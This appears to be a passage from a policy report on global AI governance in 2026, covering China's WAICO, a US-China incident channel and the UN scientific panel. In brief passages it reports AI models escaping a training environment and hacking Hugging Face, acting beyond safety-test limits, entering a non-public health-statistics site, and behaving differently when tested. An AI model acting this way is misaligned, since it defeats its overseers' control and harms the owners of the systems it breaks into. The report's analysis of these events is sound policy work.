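| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The table uses SESEC's regional grouping. Pakistan and Laos sent deputy prime ministers to the July ceremony. Most of the later signatories had their diplomats in Beijing sign, although Brunei and Togo sent ministers, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 members, one more than in this table, but did not name the additional member.

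SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is somewhat high, since the countries have about 3.3 billion people, or 40 percent of the world total, including 1.4 billion in China.

Predictably, no member of the G7, the EU or the OECD is among the 37. More interestingly, several large developing countries are also missing: India, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the ten BRICS countries (India, Egypt and the Emirates) are thus absent, although BRICS endorsed a very similar agenda for AI in 2025. Thailand is not on the list either, even though its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

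Some of the countries that stayed out risk a lot by angering Washington. In August it drafted a warning against belonging to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica, whose members include India and the Emirates. Russia, Iran and Cuba cannot legally buy advanced American chips, so they had nothing to lose by joining. But fear of Washington does not fully explain who joined, since Malaysia hosts large data centres that run on American processors and still signed on the first day. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa also signed that day, which makes it hard to dismiss WAICO as a group of China's client states.

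China has recruited most successfully in its own region, where seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have joined the organization. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" there by helping with AI skills, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### Where a study of fifteen institutions placed WAICO

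In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues, a team of four researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, asked what WAICO would add to existing bodies. Their study scored fifteen institutions and instruments on membership, machinery and priorities. Its orientation index adds a text's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety.

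Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how strongly the founding text stresses it. A text that gave full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety but none to rights would score 3 − 1 = +2.

| Institution or instrument | Orientation | Breadth of membership (0 to 1) | Emphasis on development (0 to 2) | Machinery (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
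| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The researchers place only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative in the corner of their map where membership is open to all and the agenda leans towards sovereignty and development. They conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation in that position, and they interpret it as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones.

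The study has serious limits, several of which it acknowledges. It picked its cases and scored them by hand, without testing whether other coders would reach the same scores. WAICO did not yet have a charter, so the study had to score it from a statement of intentions, while it scored several rivals from negotiated legal texts. New organisations usually promise something to everybody, and lawyers narrow the promises later.

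The index is skewed because it adds three terms and subtracts only two. It runs from −2 to +3, and a text that stresses all five equally scores +1 instead of 0. A long and generous founding statement will therefore look closer to China's agenda than it is. Whether the corner is "empty" also depends on where one draws its edge. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state, gets the maximum score for development and scores +1.0 overall, only half a point below China's 2023 initiative. Moving the edge slightly to the left would put this well-established text in the same corner as WAICO.

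The researchers address one obvious objection, that they left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that has almost every state as a member and has worked on the digital divide for decades. They reply that it is a technical agency and that their claim concerns only general organisations for governing AI. This makes the claim defensible but quite narrow. WAICO's combination of features is new, but each feature already exists in other bodies.

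### How the study's predictions turned out

Guey and colleagues published three expectations for the finished organisation, which is more than most commentators on WAICO did.

The researchers expected members to be mostly developing countries that are largely absent from the Western-led bodies, and this has happened. They based the forecast on reports of which regions China was inviting, so it was not difficult to make.

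They also expected no political condition for joining. The agreement, as SESEC describes it, is consistent with this, since it is open to any state and commits members to sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". Members must accept the principles of the UN Charter, but every UN member already has. Only a rejected application would show whether the Council can turn away a willing government.

The last expectation was that WAICO would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, which is based on shared democratic values. The Partnership had 44 members after it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, and three of them, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, are now also in WAICO. If 37 of the UN's 193 members had joined WAICO at random, the overlap would have been about eight. Three is therefore a small overlap, although the study set no threshold for how many would have been too many. These three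 governments apparently see no contradiction in belonging to both, and Serbia even chaired the Partnership.

All three expectations held, but they concern only who joins WAICO and on what terms. A sceptic who thought the organisation was purely symbolic would have made the same predictions, so their success does not show whether it will do anything.

On machinery, the signed agreement would raise WAICO's score from 1 out of 5 in June to 3, level with the UN bodies. WAICO now has a charter, a list of members and, at least on paper, a Secretariat, each worth one point.

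### Whether poorer states get anything from it

The first argument for WAICO is that governments want capacity-building, which they ranked first in the UN's consultations that summer. Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in their sample made development central, while six of the other seven did. A commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argues that developing countries have far too little say and that governance is badly fragmented. The first complaint is fair, but a new organisation does nothing to reduce fragmentation, since it adds one more body to a crowded field.

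According to an AI-written summary published by Caixin Global, Xi also made practical pledges in Shanghai: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with blocs including ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu in 30 countries.

A working storm warning would help Mozambique more than any declaration on AI. The training offer is more modest than it sounds, since 5,000 places over five years is only 1,000 a year. If they all went to WAICO's other members, each would get about 27 a year, and fewer if China spreads them across the developing world as promised. Twenty-seven trained officials could help a small regulator in Lesotho a lot, but would make little difference to Indonesia.

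Sceptics can point out that China made these promises, not WAICO. Beijing could train the officials and install the weather system without a treaty, and it plans to run the application centres with regional blocs that long predate the organisation. On this view, WAICO is mostly symbolic. It gives Xi a founding ceremony attended by the UN secretary-general, and it gives small states publicity and some goodwill in Beijing. The missing budget supports this reading. The speed of ratification counts slightly against it, as does Kazakhstan's offer to host a regional office, because governments do not usually seek to host an organisation they expect to be inactive.

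European observers worry more about standards. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". SESEC works for standards bodies that compete with China's, so it has a reason to worry, but there is evidence for its concern. Six of WAICO's founders are members of the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which links telecoms authorities in post-Soviet countries. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions, followed by interoperability and support for open source.

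WAICO could make Chinese standards the local ones without breaking any rules or forcing anyone to adopt them. Suppose a Zambian ministry wants software for spotting crop disease, and WAICO introduces it to a Chinese supplier. The supplier brings its own data formats, security certificates and test methods, and WAICO trains the ministry's staff to use them. When the ministry later buys a second system, it will ask for one that works with the first. An Indian or Korean bidder then has to rebuild its product to Chinese specifications or lose the contract.

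This is the most plausible account of what China stands to gain, and Zambia could still benefit. Common standards make equipment cheaper and easier to repair, and the complete packages of the American AI Exports Program would have much the same effect in favour of the United States. The important question is whether members can change a Chinese draft or choose a different standard. The sceptics are right about WAICO if China supplies the drafts, the staff and most of the money, and the Council only approves. If the Council had ever rejected or rewritten a Chinese proposal, that would be good evidence that they are wrong, but it has no record of decisions so far.

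Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely serve as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position and then take it to larger forums such as the UN. This role would require little money and suits the third work priority. But agreeing on a position would be harder than it looks, because countries such as Brazil and Russia want quite different things from AI governance.

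### What open-weight models deliver without an organisation

China's most useful contribution to poorer countries may be its cheap, open AI models, which it can share without a treaty. At the UN dialogue in July, Chinese officials described the models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, TNW reports. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, praised China's open-source work in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global.

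A university in Nairobi can download the weights of a Chinese model, run it on its own machines and train it further on Swahili texts. It needs no licence from Beijing, pays no fee and keeps its data on site. If relations between China and Kenya break down, the model will still work. Chinese diplomats could point to this advantage after the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

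Anyone can copy open weights for free, but running them costs money. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so loading it requires at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most suitable processors are American designs, so a country may need Washington's permission to get the hardware on which it runs a Chinese model. Smaller models fit on one processor or even a laptop and are good enough for many clinics and schools, but they do not match frontier models.

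A government that downloads a model also has no support service to contact when something goes wrong. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot fix copies already in circulation. A health ministry with three software engineers lacks the staff to test such a model for dangerous mistakes. WAICO could add to what its members get from downloads by testing models for them or lending them computing power.

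The releases give countries little reason to join. Thailand and Nigeria can download the same files as Laos and Cameroon, so membership brings no privileged access. The agreement, as far as SESEC describes it, also does not protect members if China changes its policy. It encourages members to build open-source software together but does not oblige China to let its companies keep publishing their best models, and Beijing is already considering limits on foreign access to those models.

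## The channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents

China and the United States compete for partners in AI, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel, a line for either government to warn the other of a serious event involving an AI model. They have not published how it will work. Most public information about the talks comes from one side's account of what both had agreed.

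### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to China-US Focus, the delegations made no decisions and issued no joint statement. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks under Biden.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their own summaries of the meeting. But the commitment does not cover early-warning systems or non-nuclear weapons, and neither side offered the other a way to verify compliance.

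Unofficial talks continued. A group of experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had met eleven times by January 2025. According to a Brookings transcript (2025), the head of the American delegation said that a lack of shared definitions had held the group back early on, so the two teams wrote a glossary. A later Brookings assessment (2026) attributes the group's survival to mutual interest rather than trust.

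### Beijing, New York and Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). They also agreed to set up a board for trade and another for investment. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' summaries and concludes that the Board of Trade seems designed to exclude AI and export controls.

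Both countries had AI accidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a training environment and hacked Hugging Face. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, later acted outside the limits of a safety test, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese side confirmed only that AI had come up. Its official summary did not mention the proposal.

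Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the first matching American and Chinese texts. The White House fact sheet and the Chinese list both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

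The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. That difference is harmless in itself, but the two governments need to agree on the meaning of terms such as "incident", which neither text defines. The Chinese list also states that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI accident ever looks like an attack, that memorandum may matter as much as the new channel.

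Kratsios, who had already rejected global governance on Washington's behalf, immediately wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject. An exchange on testing would probably be more useful than a warning line, since it could prevent accidents.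 But the main American measure of a model's hacking ability is classified, so it is unclear how much Bessent's colleagues could share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These promises differ, because a drone that picks its own target would break the first but might not break the second if a general had ordered the operation.

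Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control", a phrase about AI in general. Bessent's claim covers far more military activity than the Lima statement did, but the evidence that China accepts it is weaker. Neither side had explained how the agreement would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

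The Korea Times took the promised November exchange to mean the leaders' own summit, which took place. If the dialogue instead means officials working through an agenda, it probably has not begun. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date, and neither appears to have reported a working session since. The dialogue has produced no published text of its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

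### What a working channel needs

A channel needs a rule for which events to report, a contact on each side, agreed contents for the messages, a duty to respond, and protection for the secrets they reveal.

A Cold War agreement offers a model for deciding which AI incidents should trigger a notification. In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Officers on both sides could recognise such an event. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria of this kind for AI, or a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

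A channel between China and the United States can fail when neither side has a duty to respond. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

Suppose a criminal group in a third country downloads an open-weight model made by a Chinese company. The group trains away the model's safeguards and uses hundreds of copies to attack the payment systems of American hospitals, partly through rented servers in China. American investigators recognise the model within hours but do not know who is running it.

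| Part of the channel | What officials would have to know in this case | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Is the attack serious enough to report? Does a copy that strangers downloaded still count as a Chinese model? | Both sides agreed on "incidents". The US proposed a national security threshold. No public definition |
| Contact | Who in Beijing answers at 3 a.m., and can that person reach the developer and the owner of the servers? | No public information |
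| Content | Must the message name the model, the targets and the evidence? | Undefined |
| Duty to respond | How soon must Beijing acknowledge the message, and must it act against the servers? | Undefined |
| Protection for secrets | Who may read the message, and may they use it for anything else? | Undefined |

Open weights make the trigger for an alert especially hard to define. Bessent describes each country alerting the other to serious incidents involving its own models, which assumes that the model's country of origin will know first. That is plausible when an American company's agents escape from a test. But when an incident involves a downloaded model, the victim knows first, and the developer may find out from the news. The channel would therefore have to carry questions from the victim as well as warnings from the country of origin.

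The content of the reply matters because Washington has to decide whether the Chinese state is behind the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that it is. If an innocent government would always deny involvement and a guilty one would deny it 80 percent of the time, a denial lowers the chance only to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70), or about 26 percent. If an innocent government would hand over the server logs 80 percent of the time and a guilty one 20 percent, receiving the logs lowers the chance from 30 percent to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 10 percent.

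So a bare denial is unlikely to persuade Washington, and the evidence that would persuade it would also reveal how the Chinese authorities monitor their own networks. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information. In the hospital case, that might be a list of the servers involved, which would help stop the attack even if it did not establish who ordered it.

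In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. This advice is sensible but has limits. Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest when the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

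### Why each government distrusts the other

American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). They also believe they must win the AI race. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). In the CNBC interview about Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

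Another American worry is that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that China has sought them for joining earlier bilateral arrangements. If both governments think they need the channel about equally, neither can extract concessions for joining it.

Beijing suspects that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back, and accuses Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and for cooperation with China to achieve it, but he also wanted to keep the restrictions on selling China advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering". China is behind in AI and short of chips, so it has reason to doubt a proposal that everybody slow down while the chip restrictions remain.

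China also has doubts about American oversight. Its officials have expressed concern that the United States does not regulate its most advanced models enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint. After the summer's break-ins that is a reasonable concern, and it gives Beijing a motive of its own to want warnings. Another sign is that two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, citing the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). (It is also a convenient reason to keep good technology at home.)

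### Why chip controls stayed out

Greer said after the New York talks that they had not covered export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc notes that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The most likely reason for leaving them out is that China could otherwise have asked for chips in exchange for safety cooperation, and could have suspended the channel each time Washington tightened the controls.

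So far the dispute over chips has stayed separate from the talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres, and Xi still met Trump three days later. A warning line can work without any agreement on chips, but an agreement to slow down AI development probably cannot, because computing power strongly affects how fast each side can go.

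The AI talks are closely tied to trade because Bessent and He also lead the economic talks, and AsiaOne expects the Miami summit to settle the fate of the tariff truce. A dispute over soybeans could therefore delay naming a contact for AI emergencies. Putting security or technical officials in charge of the channel would make that less likely, but they would not have Bessent's access to the president.

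### Two governments and everybody else

The case for leaving AI incidents to the United States and China is that they have most of the world's AI computing power and can give orders to nearly all frontier developers. Warnings also have to be fast and often secret, which is not possible in a meeting of 193 governments. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

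The main objection, from Liu, is that the relationship that emerged from Beijing is "bilateral, leader-centric, and transactional", and allies may hear about decisions on technology controls only after Washington and Beijing have made them. The victims of an incident may also live outside both countries. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of a website for Australian health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Australia would have learned nothing about the incident through the new channel. Washington and Beijing could also set the threshold at threats to their own national security, which would leave out accidents that would be disasters for a smaller country.

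This objection is much stronger against joint rules than against warnings. A warning from Washington to Beijing takes nothing away from Kenya or Australia. If the two governments agreed on how much testing a model needs before release, they would be deciding how much risk people in other countries bear, and those countries would deserve a say. Even for warnings, each government could promise to alert any third country whose systems are affected, but the September texts contain no such promise.

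The channel could partly restore a place for leaders to discuss the dangers of frontier models, which the AI summits have stopped providing since Bletchley. It would also supply information, though only to the two governments and mostly after an incident. It cannot replace testing before release, and neither state has agreed to any penalty for staying silent.

Another weakness on the American side is that Washington can pass on only what it knows. State law sets the duties to report accidents, so a company could meet California's usual deadline and still leave the officials who are supposed to warn Beijing uninformed for two weeks.

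## The United Nations scientific panel and global dialogue

A warning line between Washington and Beijing does little for other governments, most of which have no frontier developer to question and no institute that can test a model. The United Nations now offers them a scientific panel that reports on AI every year and an annual meeting where all member states can discuss its findings. Neither can give orders to a government or a company.

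### What resolution 79/325 created

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, world leaders promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly set them up on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
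|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | All member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| What it does | One summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on single topics | Up to two days of discussion a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| What comes out | An assessment of existing research, without recommendations | A summary by the co-chairs and, in 2027, "common understandings" among governments |
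| Who chooses its co-chairs | The panel's members | The president of the General Assembly |

Each pair of co-chairs must include one person from a developed country and one from a developing country. Both bodies must stay out of military AI, so they could not address the promise of human control that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. They received no budget of their own. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources", and the Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily.

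The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States could have demanded one, as it did the same day for a text on cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It did not contest the AI panel until six months later, when the Assembly had to appoint the members.

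### How the members were chosen, and the American vote

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats. According to the *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended a list, which could include no UN employees and no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They elected Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

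On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

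The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, cited sovereignty and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She added that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

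Much of this objection does not apply, because neither body can dictate or regulate anything. But the United States has some reason to watch the "common understandings" planned for 2027, because non-binding wording can end up in law, as the OECD's definition of an AI system did in Europe.

### Why the panel makes no recommendations

The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, Bengio said that if the panel recommended policies, its work would become politicised and governments would trust its evidence less. Ressa said that leaving out prescriptions makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

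The obvious comparison for the UN's AI panel is its climate panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how governments help set the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. Their involvement makes it harder for them to disown the findings, but each cycle takes six or seven years. An AI report that took that long would describe models nobody uses any more. The AI panel has no government approval stage, and Ressa said its members wrote the first report in about a month and a half.

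During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

At the July briefing, just after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's job, and Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". The Geneva meeting made no prescriptions, because the resolution called only for discussion and a summary. Keeping evidence separate from recommendations protects the evidence,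 but governments still need a forum where they can agree on how to act on it.

The panel has not kept strictly to scientific assessment either. Its members write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists, which is close to a recommendation and favours the organisation that houses the panel.

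### What the first report found

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is organised in seven domains:

1. AI science, advances and likely trajectories
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic effects
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, personal autonomy and child safety
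7. Management, governance and reliability

The panel's best-known finding is that three-quarters of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters is in the United States, with most of the rest in China. These shares come from outside researchers and exclude any cluster whose owner has kept it secret. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and 91 percent of notable models came from private companies. Decisions about safeguards and release therefore rest mostly with a few firms in two countries.

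The panel's main argument is that governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", an idea it shares with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. The panel gives several reasons why the evidence comes late. Developers know more about their models than anybody else and largely design the safety tests themselves. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. Many tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

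Whether a government should act early depends on how much damage could happen while it waits, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a safeguard costs 10, and there is a 30 percent chance that a new capability will do damage of 100 without it. The government can pay 10 now, or wait a year to learn whether the danger is real and pay only if it is. If no damage happens in that year, waiting is better because it costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. If half the damage happens in that year, waiting costs 0.3 × (10 + 50) = 18 on average, so acting now is better even though the safeguard will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Acting now is better whenever a real danger would do more than about 23 of damage during the year.

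A government facing this choice would most like to know how quickly harm would arrive and whether anyone could undo it. The panel warns that mistakes with AI are not always reversible, but it seldom estimates the cost of delay for a particular risk. It acknowledges that it cannot yet conclude how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, what AI will do to employment, or whether existing governance works. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effects, so it cannot tell governments which foreign AI law is worth copying.

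The panel can only synthesise existing research. It has no right to see unreleased models, the American government's classified hacking benchmark or the audits promised under the White House Accord. Its report gives small countries a reliable summary of public knowledge that they would struggle to produce themselves, but it cannot replace the information that developers and the American government keep private.

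### The Geneva session

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By that count, about 30 member states sent no delegation. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

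The American and European speakers hardly addressed each other's concerns. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States, talked about adoption, growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for "a credible, independent scientific baseline" for later talks, to help avoid a race to the bottom. Europe was thus endorsing the panel whose membership the United States had voted against five months earlier.

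The organisers had consulted widely since January and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, but this is weak evidence of wider support because people who dislike the process had little reason to take part. The difference over priorities is more informative, because only governments will negotiate the text in 2027.

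The ranking may reflect what governments can control rather than how much they care about safety. Most of them cannot influence how a Californian or Chinese company tests its models, but they can train officials and buy computers. Capacity and safety also overlap more than the ranking suggests. In one case in the United Nations report, machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry that has the staff to test a translation tool before nurses use it gains both capacity and safety. Governments that want training and campaigners who want safeguards could probably agree on funding such testing.

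The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and described broad support for narrowing the divides in AI, protecting human rights and cooperating across borders. Protecting children was among the most frequent themes, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Center thinks the format's main weakness is that including every country, which makes the process legitimate, also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

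Another new body, the AI for Good Global Commission, met in Geneva that week. It brings together heads of state and government, UN agency heads and technology executives. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched it on 2 July with the heads of Salesforce and the ITU. Tanner and colleagues put its membership at about 44, including the leaders of Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It first met on 8 July and made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

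The Commission gives smaller states direct access to the companies that sell chips and models, which a crowded plenary cannot provide. It also lets those companies present more sales as the answer to inequality. Connecting people to the internet is a worthy aim, but governments and companies already agree on it, and the Commission has so far avoided harder subjects such as who tests the models.

### Whether the panel is independent

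The sharpest criticism of the panel came from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, a week after the panel published its preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers cannot check whether panel members are acting for a company or government. They do not accuse any member of doing so.

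Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, paid for the panel's work. The panel thanked them but did not state the amounts or any conditions. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but the report contains no declarations. This matters because, as Oweke notes, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. They ask for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, a written method for handling disagreement, pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

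The panel does not seem to have answered its critics directly, but its report gives a partial defence. Members serve as UN "experts on mission", which means they promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel states that it had full discretion over the content, which suggests that governments did not edit the text. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on substance.

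That reasonably answers concerns about interference by states, but not about money or employers. A member who promises to ignore instructions may still depend for their salary on a company that the panel assesses. Publishing the declarations would take almost no effort and would remove the easiest criticism to make. Britain made a similar request on the day of the vote, when it urged members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public.

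The complaint that the report hides disagreement is partly right. Ressa said the report contains "the minimum we all agree on", so members left out findings that some of them rejected. Yet the panel's mandate is to record disagreements as well as consensus, and it does so on the economy. The report presents a study that found falling employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. It includes much less about who doubts what on loss of control over AI, where experts also disagree.

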